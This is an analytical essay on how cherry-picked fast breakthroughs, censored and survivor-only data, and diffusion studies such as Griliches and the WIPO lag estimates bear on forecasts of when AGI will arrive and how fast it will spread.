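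People do not always use background figures when they judge a single case. *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* (Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues, 1983) describes an experiment in which participants heard what sounded like a stranger having a seizure. Most helped late or not at all, but learning this did not change other people's predictions about whether a particular participant had helped quickly. But people don't think a student is brilliant for getting an A+ in an exam where the lowest mark was an A−. Nisbett and colleagues suggest that people use background figures when they can see clearly what the full set of cases is, when chance plays an obvious part, and when their culture expects it, as it does in sport.

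Unlike a list of all the marks in a class, a list of all the technological breakthroughs that somebody might have compared with AGI has no obvious limits. A base rate taken from such a list is therefore easier to dismiss than a class average, sometimes with good reason.

### From the laboratory to AI

These experiments concerned welfare, companies, money and feelings, and none of them asked people to forecast a technology. Gilovich (1981), in *Seeing the past in the present*, came closest to testing historical analogies. He gave students descriptions of an invented international crisis, with details that recalled either the approach to the Second World War or Vietnam. The details had no bearing on what to do about the crisis, but students who read the Second World War version were more inclined to recommend intervention.

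Something similar could easily happen with AI. People who call for a "Manhattan Project for AI" usually mean a project of that size and urgency, but the phrase may also bring to mind a bomb that was ready in three years. Stories about fission and flight may influence AI forecasts the way the founder lists influenced bets. This is an inference, but a reasonable one, because selection neglect has appeared in quite different settings and among professionals as well as novices.

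The experiments probably apply least to the people who have thought most about AI timelines. These people argue in public, and their critics can supply the cases they left out, as Aird did for Ord. Ord's 80% interval of 3 to 100 years is also not what we would expect from someone who took the Wright brothers as typical. The experiments apply better to someone who reads one essay and concludes that AGI must be close.

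### When one case should be enough

It can be sensible to draw a general conclusion from a single case. John Stuart Mill asked in 1843 why one instance is sometimes enough, while thousands of agreeing instances are sometimes not. Nisbett and colleagues answer that it depends on how much the things in question vary, and they found that ordinary people reason this way.

In one study, 46 students imagined exploring a little-known island. Students who read that one sample of a rare element called floridium burned with a green flame most often guessed that 100% of floridium would do so. They were just as willing to generalise from the skin colour of one member of a local tribe. They were more cautious about body weight. Even students who read about twenty tribesmen, all obese, gave lower estimates than students gave for floridium after one sample. The students seem to have known that people vary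 in weight more than samples of an element vary in how they burn.

By this test, the speed of one breakthrough is a poor guide to the speed of the next. The thirteen technologies that Gross and colleagues studied developed at very different speeds, from the video recorder, which spread quickly in Britain, to solar power, which had a long wait between stages. Using the atomic bomb's timetable to predict AGI's assumes that breakthroughs are as alike as samples of floridium.

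A single example should carry more weight with someone who thought fast breakthroughs were impossible, because one real case refutes that belief no matter how it was found. This cannot explain the 55-point gap in the founder experiment, because participants had just read that unicorns with both kinds of founder existed.

Yudkowsky's explanation of bad forecasts may make a single case more informative than it seems. If nearly every expert without a worked-out plan says "fifty years" only because they cannot see how to do it, then these experts are fairly alike, and one well-documented example tells us something about the others. Wilbur Wright's remark to his brother would then be good evidence that AI researchers who cannot see a route to AGI do not know how far off it is, but it would not be evidence that AGI is two years away.

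## What can a hand-picked fast case show?

A single breakthrough is a poor guide to the speed of the next, and a worse one if somebody chose it for being fast. How much worse depends on how many other cases they could have chosen, which people who cite such examples rarely mention. A few simple calculations show how much that number matters.

### The fastest of many

Project durations are usually skewed, since a technology that typically takes 30 years can easily arrive 40 years late but cannot arrive 40 years early. Statisticians often describe such durations with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the durations follow a bell curve. If breakthroughs take a median of 30 years, close to the 32 years that Gross and colleagues found for energy technologies, and the natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 1, about two-thirds of breakthroughs take between 11 and 82 years.

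Now imagine that someone collects *n* of these breakthroughs and tells people only about the quickest. The quickest takes longer than *t* years only if all of them do. If F(t) is the chance that a single breakthrough takes *t* years or less, and the breakthroughs do not affect one another, the chance that all of them take longer is (1 − F(t)) multiplied by itself *n* times. The median time for the quickest is the *t* at which this chance is one half:

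(1 − F(t))ⁿ = ½, which gives F(t) = 1 − 2^(−1/n)

For a pool of 20 breakthroughs, the right-hand side is 0.034, so the fastest of the 20 typically takes a time that only 3.4% of single breakthroughs would beat. Under the assumed distribution, that time is 1.82 standard deviations below the median, or 30 × e^(−1.82), which is about 5 years. The same formula, reversed, gives the slowest case.

| Breakthroughs in the pool | Median breakthrough | Fastest, typically | Slowest, typically |
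|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 years | 10 years | 93 years |
| 20 | 30 years | 5 years | 186 years |
| 100 | 30 years | 2.6 years | 350 years |

Breakthroughs are no faster in the bottom row than in the top row. The fastest case drops from ten years to less than three only because the person choosing it had more cases to pick from. Someone who wanted to show that technology is slow could pick a breakthrough that took 350 years from the same 100.

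A listener who knows only that the fastest case took five years cannot work out how long breakthroughs usually take. A pool of 5 breakthroughs with a median of 15 years, a pool of 20 with a median of 30 and a pool of 100 with a median of 60 would all typically produce a fastest case of about five years. Someone who knows the size of the pool can estimate the median from the fastest case, but the stories about Fermi and the Wright brothers don't include that number.

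An extreme record does support the modest conclusion that durations vary a lot. If the standard deviation of the logarithms were 0.5 instead of 1, the fastest of 100 would typically take nearly 9 years. Learning that a few breakthroughs took two or three years is therefore a reason to be less sure of any single date, including a distant one.

A commenter on *Failures in technology forecasting?* objected that very small samples can still be useful. The commenter's example, from Hubbard's book *How to Measure Anything*, was that a person who has no idea how heavy a gram is will learn a great deal from the weight of one jelly baby picked at random from the packet. The same is true of breakthroughs. Under the assumptions above, one breakthrough drawn at random has about a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of 2.7 of the median, whereas the fastest of 100 is typically off by a factor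 of nearly 12. Aird replied that he worried less about how few the famous cases were than about whether they were representative.

### How the examples were found

Selection also affects how much the examples should change someone's opinion. For example, two people might hear about four fast breakthroughs, one having thought that half of all breakthroughs are fast and the other that 5% are.

If someone drew four breakthroughs at random and all four were fast, that would be powerful evidence that fast breakthroughs are common. The chance of this happening is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, if half of all breakthroughs are fast, but 0.05⁴, or about six in a million, if only 5% are. The result would therefore favour the first possibility by 10,000 to 1.

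If somebody instead searched through 100 breakthroughs for fast ones and reported four, the listeners have learned only that the 100 included at least four. This is practically certain if half of breakthroughs are fast. But if 5% are fast, the 100 should contain about five, and the chance of at least four is 74%. The evidence therefore favours the view that half are fast by only about 1.35 to 1. A listener who began at 50% for each view should move to 57% for that one, whereas the same four stories from a random draw would have taken them to 99.99%.

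Aird makes the same argument against the famous list of experts' mistakes. He guesses that Ord and Yudkowsky either looked for forecasts that suited their point or chose them from a larger set they already knew. In a footnote to *Failures in technology forecasting?*, he adds that such a search would be almost as likely to turn up four mistakes if experts' technology forecasts were right 99% of the time as if they were right 1% of the time.

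Whether he is correct depends on how many forecasts there were to search. If experts are wrong 1% of the time, 1,000 forecasts should include about ten mistakes, and a searcher is almost certain to find four. Among only 100 forecasts, the searcher would have about a 2% chance of finding four, and the stories would favour the gloomier view of experts by 54 to 1. Scientists have surely made far more than 1,000 forecasts about technology, but far fewer were confident denials by a leading figure in the field, which are the kind that mainly interest Ord and Yudkowsky. Finding four is more impressive if stricter rules for what counts as an example make the pool smaller.

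It also matters whether a search found other fast cases. If a thorough search of 100 breakthroughs found only four fast ones, that would be overwhelming evidence for the 5% view, because if half of breakthroughs were fast, the search would have found about fifty. Aird noticed that Ord, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell all use the same few cases. He thinks this is probably because they influenced one another or shared a source, but it might also be a weak sign that clear examples are hard to find.

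People who reject the stories can be selective too. One commenter told Aird that the flaws he had found were probably no worse than those of the average twentieth-century forecast, and that critics have a lot of freedom to find reasons not to count a forecast as serious. This is a good objection, because a critic who investigates the context of every mistaken denial but accepts every correct one at face value will make experts look better than they are. Aird himself quotes Muehlhauser, who has written about long-range forecasting, as saying that people who think such forecasting is feasible tend to list a few old forecasts that now look prescient, while people who think it is impossible list a few that failed badly. The obvious remedy is to decide which cases count before finding out how they turned out.

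### Projects that have not finished

Even a list with fair rules can mislead if it includes only completed projects. Suppose a historian follows ten research projects, each for 30 years from its start. Four succeed, after 5, 10, 15 and 20 years, and the other six are still unfinished after 30. The four successes took 12.5 years on average, so anyone who studied only these would think the field moved quickly. But across all ten, the typical project takes more than 30 years.

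Statisticians call the durations of the six unfinished projects censored, because the historian knows only that each will take more than 30 years. Survival analysis is a family of methods for using this kind of partial knowledge. Medical researchers rely on it because most of their studies end while some of the patients are still alive. As *An Introduction to Survival Statistics* explains, researchers in other disciplines use the same methods to study the time to events other than death.

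The most common method is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, set out for cancer researchers. It estimates the share of projects that are still unfinished at any time by going through the finishes in order:

S(t_j) = S(t_{j−1}) × (1 − d_j / n_j)

Here S is the share of projects still unfinished, which starts at 1. Just before the *j*th finish time, n_j projects are still running and under observation, and d_j of them finish at that time. For the historian's ten projects, S comes to 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 = 6/10, the same as a simple count gives.

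The method is useful when the historian has followed some projects for a shorter time. Suppose two of the six unfinished projects began late and had run for only 8 years when the study ended. They are among the ten projects under observation at year 5 but not among the seven at year 10, so the estimate becomes 9/10 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5, or 51%. Leaving the two out would give 50%, and assuming they went 30 years without success would give 60%. The Kaplan-Meier estimate uses exactly what the historian knows about them, which is that they did not finish in their first 8 years.

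Ignoring censoring does not always cause a large error. Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, simulated 1,000 cases with a true median of 25 and cut off observation early for about 31% of them. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the median was 25.09. Using only the finished cases gave 22.06, about 12% too low. The historian's error is much larger because 60% of the projects had not finished, and the share for ambitious technologies could easily be higher.

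Some of the six projects may also have closed down, and these need different treatment. The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that projects the historian loses sight of are as likely to finish later as those that stay under observation. Clark and colleagues warn that medical studies can break this assumption, for example when patients withdraw from a trial because they are getting worse. A closed project breaks it completely, because it cannot finish later. If three of the six closed in year 3, and the historian treated them as if they had only lost sight of them, the method would estimate that 57% of projects finish within 30 years, although only 40% did.

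Statisticians solve this by treating closure as a competing risk, an event that prevents the one they are studying. Failing to do so can distort estimates considerably. Alligon and colleagues describe a study of stem cell transplant patients in which treating deaths as censored put the chance of relapse within five years at 0.515. Treating death as a competing risk put it at 0.316.

All this makes the 32-year median for energy technologies, which covers only successes, look optimistic as a guide to new ideas.

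The opposite error makes technological progress look slow. It occurs when observers start watching late and miss the cases that had already finished. Statisticians call this left truncation. A list of famous unsolved problems has this fault because it leaves out every problem solved before it could become famous. Estimating from this list how long research problems last would give much too high a figure. In the simulation by Alligon and colleagues, late observation hid 42% of the cases, and an analysis that ignored this overestimated how long cases lasted.

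Sceptics who judge AGI by fusion power come close to this error, because they pick a technology known for its delays, which excludes any that worked within five years. A survival analysis would include fusion as an unfinished project that has lasted more than seventy years so far, alongside the projects that succeeded quickly.

### When two surprises are enough

Daniel Kokotajlo gave the best defence of the famous stories in a comment on *Failures in technology forecasting?*. He argued that even cherry-picked anecdotes can be useful evidence if the set they come from is small enough. Suppose there have been only 100 important technological advances, including nuclear weapons and aeroplanes. Then at least 2% of important advances took almost the whole world by surprise, which suggests at least a 2% chance that the next one will. Kokotajlo thought these two might be among the 20 most important,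 which would raise the minimum to 10%.

This works because it supplies the total missing from the stories. Nobody has to check the other 98 advances, because finding more surprises among them could only raise the figure. It also doesn't matter that somebody went looking for the two surprises, because the list contains the same number however they are found.

The argument holds only if people can list the important advances without considering how suddenly each one arrived. Anyone would list nuclear weapons, but it would be easy to forget something like the shipping container, which changed world trade without any one dramatic event. If lists tend to leave out such advances, they contain too few slow cases, and 2% is too high. Kokotajlo admitted that he had no principled way of judging importance, and the minimum depends heavily on that judgement, because two surprises are 10% of a list of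 20 but only 0.2% of a list of 1,000.

The two cases must also be real surprises. The idea of the bomb was already familiar and only its timing surprised people, so counting just the advances that people had not imagined would exclude it and halve the minimum.

Even if both cases count, they show only that at least 2% of past advances were surprises, and the next advance could have a lower chance of being one. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate starts at about 0.2% for two surprises in 100 advances, and at about 1% for two in 20.

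Kokotajlo's reply is therefore strongest for people who expect AGI to matter about as much as nuclear weapons or flight, because few technologies have mattered that much. It only weakly supports claims about technology in general. Aird accepted the point for the most important technologies, which he agreed were the relevant ones, but added that Ord and Yudkowsky sometimes write as if they were describing technology forecasts more generally.

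The minimum also doesn't show when AGI will arrive. If it is 10%, there is at least a 10% chance that AGI will take most people by surprise whenever it comes, which could be in three years or in sixty. A government might reasonably prepare for AGI because of that figure, but could not use it to work out how likely AGI is within five years.

### Hirschman's eleven projects

The economist Albert Hirschman built a theory on a few chosen cases, and others later checked it against thousands, which rarely happens. He published *Development Projects Observed* in 1967 after studying 11 projects financed by the World Bank on four continents.

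Hirschman thought planners benefit from not knowing how difficult their projects will be, because if they knew, they would never start. Once they start and run into trouble, they discover they are better at solving problems than they had realised. He called this the Hiding Hand, because something seemed to be hiding the difficulties from people for their own good. One of his examples was the Karnaphuli paper mill in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. Soon after it opened, 85% of the bamboo it used for pulp flowered and died. The managers found other sources of pulp, and the mill went on employing thousands of people.

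The paper mill might have been enough evidence if Hirschman had claimed only that this sometimes happens. But he wrote that people "typically" take on new tasks because they wrongly expect them to be easy, and he called the Hiding Hand a general principle of action. He drew a conclusion about what usually happens from a few striking cases, as people do when they infer from the Wright brothers that AGI will probably come soon.

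Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tested the idea in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015). They reasoned that if Hirschman was right, projects that cost more than planned should usually bring even larger unexpected benefits. Across 2,062 large projects in 104 countries, including roads, railways, dams and power plants, costs were on average 39% higher than the planners had estimated. Benefits, measured by use in the first year, were on average 10% lower than estimated.

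Of the projects, 327 had figures for both costs and benefits. In 22% of these, the benefits exceeded their estimate by more than the costs did, as Hirschman's theory predicts. Bridges fitted the theory most often, but only in 38% of cases.

Twenty-two per cent of the 327 projects is about 70, enough for a writer who believed in the Hiding Hand to fill six books with eleven true stories each. One example is Denmark's Great Belt bridge, which cost 45% more than planned but brought 90% more benefits. Another is the light-rail line between the German towns of Karlsruhe and Bretten, where costs were 78% over the estimate and benefits were 158% over.

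Social scientists call Hirschman's mistake sampling on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome the study is meant to explain. Flyvbjerg, in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, draws on a biography of Hirschman to show how he made it. According to Hirschman's field notes, the project managers he interviewed kept telling him their projects had failed, but he preferred to look for what had worked. When a colleague objected that he discussed only cases in which people had underestimated both the difficulties and their own abilities, Hirschman privately agreed and said he had wanted "to emphasize unexpected successes", but he did not tell his readers.

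Flyvbjerg also complains that 11 projects are too few. The small number probably did less harm than the way Hirschman chose them. If the true rate is 22%, most of 11 randomly chosen projects would have fitted the theory only about one time in fifty. Even a random sample this small would therefore probably have given Hirschman evidence that he was wrong.

Hirschman may also have stopped following his cases too soon. The paper mill became a disastrous failure after he wrote about it, as one of his defenders, the management scholar Lavagnon Ika, acknowledges. In *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (2018), Flyvbjerg writes that several of Hirschman's other successes later failed too.

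The larger sample was not chosen at random either. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues included every project for which they could get good enough data, and they rejected about a quarter of the cost data they collected and half of the benefit data. Flyvbjerg thinks the missing projects probably did worse, because people often do not release the figures for badly run projects. This would bias the test in Hirschman's favor.

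Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, argues that the test misrepresents Hirschman's argument. Hirschman was interested in unintended effects and in how people solve problems, and a comparison of costs and first-year use mostly misses both. In Ika's sample of 161 World Bank projects, the Hiding Hand was more common than its opposite. But his figures came from supervisors rating projects from memory. Flyvbjerg replied that people remember their projects as better than they were, and that Ika had counted three points on his seven-point scale as failure and four as success, so random answers would have produced more successes than failures.

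*A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects* (Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins, 2023) provides a more serious challenge. It estimates the lifetime benefits of 43 dams without relying on anyone's memory, valuing the electricity at what it would have cost to generate from fossil fuels. On average, costs were 52% above the estimate, but benefits were 89% above theirs. A third of the dams went over budget and still produced a net gain, while 21% went over budget and made a loss. Only 18% of the 78 dams in Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's sample fitted Hirschman's theory.

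Part of the gap comes from the measurements. A dam can produce a net gain even if it goes far over budget and brings no more benefit than its planners expected, so a third of the dams passing this test is less impressive than it sounds. The difference between the average overruns was also only weakly significant. The projects themselves may differ too. In a working paper, Carlos Parra López finds that international development banks, unlike national governments, show little optimism in their infrastructure estimates. He credits the banks' practice of separating the people who assess a project from those who promote it, and of requiring them to revise the estimates afterwards.

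If that is right, Hirschman may have been more accurate about the World Bank projects he studied than about "project behavior in general", which he said he was explaining. The 2,062 projects are better evidence about large projects as a whole, but a planner considering a World Bank dam might learn more from the 43.

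## How long do technologies usually take to spread?

Economists' largest studies of diffusion, the spread of a technology among those who could use it, find that technologies have taken 40 to 45 years, on average, to get from invention to arrival in a given country. The averages for individual technologies range from 2 years for 4G mobile networks to 119 for steam and motor ships. These data leave out technologies that failed.

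These lags begin after a technology is invented, so they are evidence about how quickly people will adopt AGI but not about how soon anyone will build it.

### Griliches and the S-shaped curve

The usual way of measuring diffusion comes from a study of American maize. Breeders make hybrid corn seed by crossing inbred plants, and it yields 15 to 20% more than ordinary seed. American farmers began switching to it in the 1930s. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, followed the share of corn land planted with hybrids in 31 states. The share typically rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it neared its final level, which makes an S shape on a graph. He summarised each state's record with a logistic curve:

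P = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

Here P is the share of corn land planted with hybrids in year t, and K is the ceiling at which adoption levels off. The number b sets how steeply the curve climbs, and a sets when the climb happens. Growth depends on both how much adoption has already happened and how much remains. In Iowa, where b was 1.02 and the ceiling was 100%, the curve gains about 5 percentage points a year when hybrids cover 5% of the land, and about 25 points a year when they cover half.

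Rearranging the formula gives a straight line:

ln(P / (K − P)) = a + bt

The left side is −2.2 when P is 10% of the ceiling and +2.2 when it is 90%. The time between those two points is the turnover time, Δt, and it depends only on b:

Δt = 4.39 / b

In Iowa the turnover time was 4.3 years. In Tennessee, where b was 0.34, it was almost 13.

Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, warned against blaming southern farmers, such as those in Tennessee, for a late start, because breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each region and good ones for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s. Once farmers could buy the seed, they switched faster where they stood to gain more. A 15% improvement adds more bushels on an acre that already yields a lot, and earns more money on a farm with many acres of corn.

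Iowa's 4.3 years also leave out most of the history, because turnover time starts at 10% adoption. The geneticist George Shull proposed crossing inbred lines in 1908, and Donald Jones found a practical way to produce the seed in 1918, but hybrids did not reach 10% of Iowa's corn land until about 1936, 28 years after Shull's proposal. Someone could quote the 4.3 years to argue that technologies spread fast, or the 32 years from Shull's proposal to 90% coverage in 1940 to argue that they spread slowly.

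Henry Wallace, who was breeding hybrid corn himself, correctly forecast when it would spread. He wrote in a farming magazine in 1925 that nobody was selling the seed yet, but that he was certain the revolution would come "within 10 or 15 years". Hybrids went from 6% of Iowa's corn in 1935 to 90% in 1940. Wallace knew what work remained, and he founded a seed company in 1926 to help do it. His forecast was as striking as Rutherford's, but people don't usually retell forecasts that came true on schedule.

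Logistic curves describe a finished switch much better than they predict one. While adoption is low, the curve is almost exactly exponential, and the ceiling hardly affects it. A forecaster who sees a new product go from 1% to 2% of its market cannot tell from the curve whether it will stop at 10% or 100%. Griliches chose each ceiling after seeing where the data levelled off, and he called his curves "a summary device".

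### When a technology arrives and how much people use it

The share of people who have adopted a technology can also hide large differences in use. A home with one light bulb and a home with electric heating both count as having electricity. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito's *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (2006) covers about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries and finds that the logistic curve no longer fits once the data include how heavily adopters use a technology. This makes sense because the share of homes with electricity cannot pass 100%, while the amount each home uses has no such limit.

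Later studies therefore measure the adoption lag, which is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. They also measure intensity of use, which is how much people there use the technology once it has arrived.

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries and found an average of 45 years. They did not look up when each technology arrived. They inferred the date from how its use grew afterwards, with a model that, leaving out an adjustment for income, looks like this:

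ln(use) = level + trend × t + c × ln(t − T)

T is the year of arrival, and the last term bends the curve by adding c/(t − T) to the growth rate. This addition is ten times as large 5 years after arrival as 50 years after. The estimated arrival date is therefore recent if growth in a country's use of a technology is fast but slowing sharply, and long ago if growth is nearly steady.

For example, an earlier version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008), estimates that merchant ships with steam or motor engines arrived in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. Counted from the first American steamboat patent in 1788, the lags are 25, 80, 113 and 171 years. British steamships had been calling at Nigerian ports since the 1850s, but the data cover each country's own fleet.

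The model assumes that the curve bends the same way in every country. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, tested this by letting the bend vary, and could not reject the assumption in 94% of cases. This is only moderate support, because noisy data make any assumption hard to reject. Comin and Mestieri's own average, for 25 technologies in 139 countries, was 42 years.

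Comin and Mestieri also measured how intensively countries used technologies. A longer lag shifts a country's adoption curve to the right, and a lower intensity shifts it down. Average intensity outside the West was 47% of the Western level, even after allowing for lower incomes. A technology's arrival is therefore a poor guide to how much difference it makes.

### Thirty-one technologies

The most recent study of this kind is *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and copyright. It applied Comin and Mestieri's method to 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding mobile networks, electric cars, and wind and solar power, and found an average lag of 41 years.

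We can test the fast-case argument on these technologies. The three that spread fastest were 4G, the internet and 3G, with average lags of 2, 6 and 7 years. Someone who knew only about these would expect a new technology to reach a typical country in about 5 years. But the median of all 31 averages is 38 years. Someone who picked the three slowest (steam and motor ships, spinning machinery, and passenger railways) would expect about 105 years.

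The table gives some of the results. A tenth of countries had a shorter lag than the "early country", and a tenth had a longer lag than the "late country".

| Technology | Counted from | Average lag (years) | Early country | Late country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4G networks | 2009 | 2 | −1 | 4 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| 3G networks | 2001 | 7 | 2 | 10 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11 | 17 |
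| Passenger aviation | 1903 | 28 | 6 | 53 |
| Trucks | 1885 | 38 | 15 | 67 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 19 | 71 |
| Telephones | 1876 | 51 | 1 | 92 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 | 32 | 180 |

Aviation is one of the famous fast cases, but scheduled passenger flying took an average of 28 years to arrive in a country, counting from the Wright brothers' flight. Nuclear power is not among the 31, but it also slowed down after its famous breakthrough. Arnulf Grübler, who studies how technologies spread, notes in *Time for a Change* that the first commercial nuclear power station in the United States began operating 16 years after Fermi's reactor. When he was writing, some forty years after the station opened, the country had more than a hundred reactors, which generated about a fifth of its electricity.

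The same technology can reach different countries at very different times. Telephones reached the early country a year after Alexander Graham Bell invented them and the late country 91 years after that. In an earlier version of their paper, Comin and Hobijn found that air freight reached countries in sub-Saharan Africa 33 years later than the average country, and the telegraph 30 years later.

The trend lines that Fink and colleagues fitted to their data imply that a technology invented in 1900 took about 23 years to reach an advanced economy and about 35 to reach a developing one. A forecaster interested in the United States or Britain should therefore expect shorter lags than the world average. Lags may not have shrunk over time as much as these trend lines suggest.

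Most of the variation, though, is between technologies. Taken separately, technology accounts for 58% of the variation in lags and country accounts for 28%. Together they account for 72%, less than the sum because the two overlap. According to Fink and colleagues' table, neither explains the remaining 28%, though they describe it as overlap. Comin and Hobijn's earlier version gave similar figures, 66% for technology and 30% for country.

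How fast AI will spread is hard to forecast because it depends more on what kind of technology AI is than on which countries adopt it. We know which countries usually adopt technologies early, but we can't look up AI's own adoption lag, because that is what we are trying to forecast. The 31 technologies do not narrow the range much on their own.

### The failures nobody measured

All three studies chose technologies that had spread widely. Comin and Mestieri began with a data set of 104 technologies and kept 25 with good data for rich and poor countries, including the early years of use. They acknowledge that they are assuming these 25 are representative of everything invented in the period, and say they know of no more comprehensive data. Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that rich and poor countries had widely adopted.

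That assumption is very unlikely to hold. Grübler writes that a realistic history of innovations "would consist mostly of nonstarters". Supersonic airliners, for example, carried passengers only from 1976 until 2003, and a table of how long each technology took to reach a typical country would leave them out. The 41-year average therefore covers only successful technologies, and it overstates the prospects of a new invention, which may never spread.

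How much survivorship bias matters depends on the forecast. Hundreds of millions of people already use generative AI, so forecasters no longer need to seriously consider that it might never catch on. The bias is a bigger problem when predicting the spread of AI systems that nobody has built yet, or of particular uses that people may reject, such as AI judges.

Data are also missing for many countries. Fink and colleagues had data for only 2,233 of the 4,309 possible pairs of 139 countries and 31 technologies. On average, they had figures for almost 30 technologies in each of the 17 advanced economies, but for only about 12 in each African country. Heart surgery's average lag of 13 years is based on just 16 countries. Comin and Hobijn suspected that such gaps make lags in poor countries look too short, since the missing records tend to be for older technologies, which spread more slowly.

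### Estimates that did not pass

Fink and colleagues kept an estimate only if it was statistically significant, which roughly means large compared with its margin of error, and placed the technology's arrival no more than ten years before its invention. Of the 2,233 estimates, 1,275 (57%) passed both tests. Comin and Mestieri kept 65%.

A failed estimate usually reflects poor data. Comin and Hobijn found that some records were too noisy to show a bend, and that others began long after the technology arrived, when growth had already settled down. Civil wars and decolonisation had distorted the curves of some African countries. Failure rates also vary widely by technology: 71 of the 73 countries with data on mobile phones passed, compared with 49 of 139 for telephones and 23 of 110 for 2G networks. The 2G average of 8 years therefore comes from about a fifth of the countries with data.

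The tests are also more likely to reject estimates that are too early than estimates that are too late. An estimate that places a technology's arrival 30 years before its invention fails, but one that places it 30 years too late stays in the sample because the country just looks like a slow adopter. The significance test similarly favors long lags. With a standard error of 3 years, a lag of 4 years fails and a lag of 40 passes. Both tests probably raise the average lag, while the missing countries lower it, and the published figures are not enough to tell which effect is larger.

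The shortest lags are also the least exact. The first test tolerates an arrival date up to ten years before the invention, and the average lags for 4G, the internet, 3G and 2G are all under ten years. That tolerance is how the table can show the early country getting 4G a year before it was invented. We can be confident that 4G spread quickly, but not that it took 2 years instead of 4.

### Choosing when the clock starts

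Every lag also depends on the date chosen for the technology's invention. The model estimates only the year of arrival, and the researchers then subtract the invention date, so choosing a date ten years earlier makes the lag ten years longer.

The estimated lag can depend heavily on the starting date, as the two most recent studies show for synthetic fibre. Comin and Mestieri counted from 1931 and got an average lag of 29 years, while Fink and colleagues counted from 1924 and got 37. The earlier starting date accounts for 7 of the 8 extra years, since the estimated arrival barely changed.

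Fink and colleagues date the electric car from 1973, when General Motors displayed a prototype for use in cities, which gives it an average lag of 37 years. But carmakers were already selling electric cars in the 1890s, and counting from then would add about 80 years, making the electric car about as slow as the steamship. Someone who thinks the modern electric car began with good lithium-ion batteries could instead argue for a lag of only a few years. The lag for solar power also depends on the starting date. It is 56 years counting from the silicon cell of 1954, as the study does, but would be more than 130 counting from the selenium experiments of the 1870s.

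None of these dates is simply wrong, but the studies use different kinds of date for different technologies. They date ships from a patent, aeroplanes from a first flight, mobile phones from a first call and electricity from a commercial power station. They date the three generations of mobile network from their commercial launch, which came after a long period of development.

According to Grübler, a study of several hundred major innovations found that inventions typically took 15 to 40 years to become products, but the time varies widely. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, give the example of the electric dishwasher, which Mrs W. A. Cockran invented in 1889 and which went on sale in 1912. The trash compactor went on sale in 1971, a year after its inventors patented it.

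Adding 41 years to the release of ChatGPT to predict that AI will reach a typical country in the 2060s misuses the average, because much of that lag is time technologies spent becoming products, and ChatGPT was already a product when it was released. A technology can still spread slowly after its commercial launch. The lag for electricity is measured from 1882, when a working power station already had paying customers, and it still averaged 49 years. Mobile networks had an advantage over electricity because operators could often add new equipment to their existing masts, while electricity companies had to wire up whole countries.

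The figures for mobile networks also measure something easier to achieve. For most of the other technologies, the data count things that people own or use, such as cars on the road or telegrams sent, but for 2G, 3G and 4G they count the people who live within range of a signal. As soon as an operator puts up a mast, everyone within range is counted, including people who don't own a phone.

Two of the three fastest cases, 4G and 3G, are therefore not really comparable with the rest, and the figure for the third, the internet, depends heavily on its starting date. It is 6 years counting from 1983, when the internet's present communication standard came into use, but 20 counting from 1969, when its predecessor, ARPANET, carried its first message.

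If we leave out all three mobile networks because these cases are so fragile, the internet and heart surgery become the two fastest technologies, with a tie for third place at 14 years. The average lag of the top three rises from 5 years to 11, and the median of the remaining 28 technologies is 40 years, up from 38.

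## Is everything spreading faster now?

Many of the technologies behind the 41-year average are more than a century old, so someone could accept all of those lags and still argue that new technologies now spread much faster. WIPO's director general, Daren Tang (2026), makes this argument with a single comparison in his *Foreword* to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report* (2026). He writes that the telegraph, released in the 1840s, took decades to spread worldwide, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users "in just a month".

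The two halves of the comparison measure different things. The telegraph's decades are how long it took a typical country to get any telegraph service, while ChatGPT's month is how long a finished product took after launch to attract a certain number of people. That number, a hundred million, was about one in twelve people alive in the 1840s, but one in eighty in 2023. If we count countries instead, ChatGPT spread even faster than Tang suggests, because WIPO reports that people in virtually every country had tried it within days. ChatGPT spread far faster than the telegraph by any of these measures, but how much faster depends on which one we use.

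The figure of 100 million comes from the Swiss bank UBS, which used Similarweb data to estimate that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch (Reuters, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, 2023). Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly reached 100 million users in January* gives UBS's figure for the first month as 57 million, so Tang should have written two months instead of one. Wodecki's *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (2023) reports a more exact estimate of 123 million. These are estimates of website visitors, and someone who uses both a phone and a laptop may be counted twice. The site had about 13 million visitors on an average day in January, so most of the month's users did not visit on a typical day.

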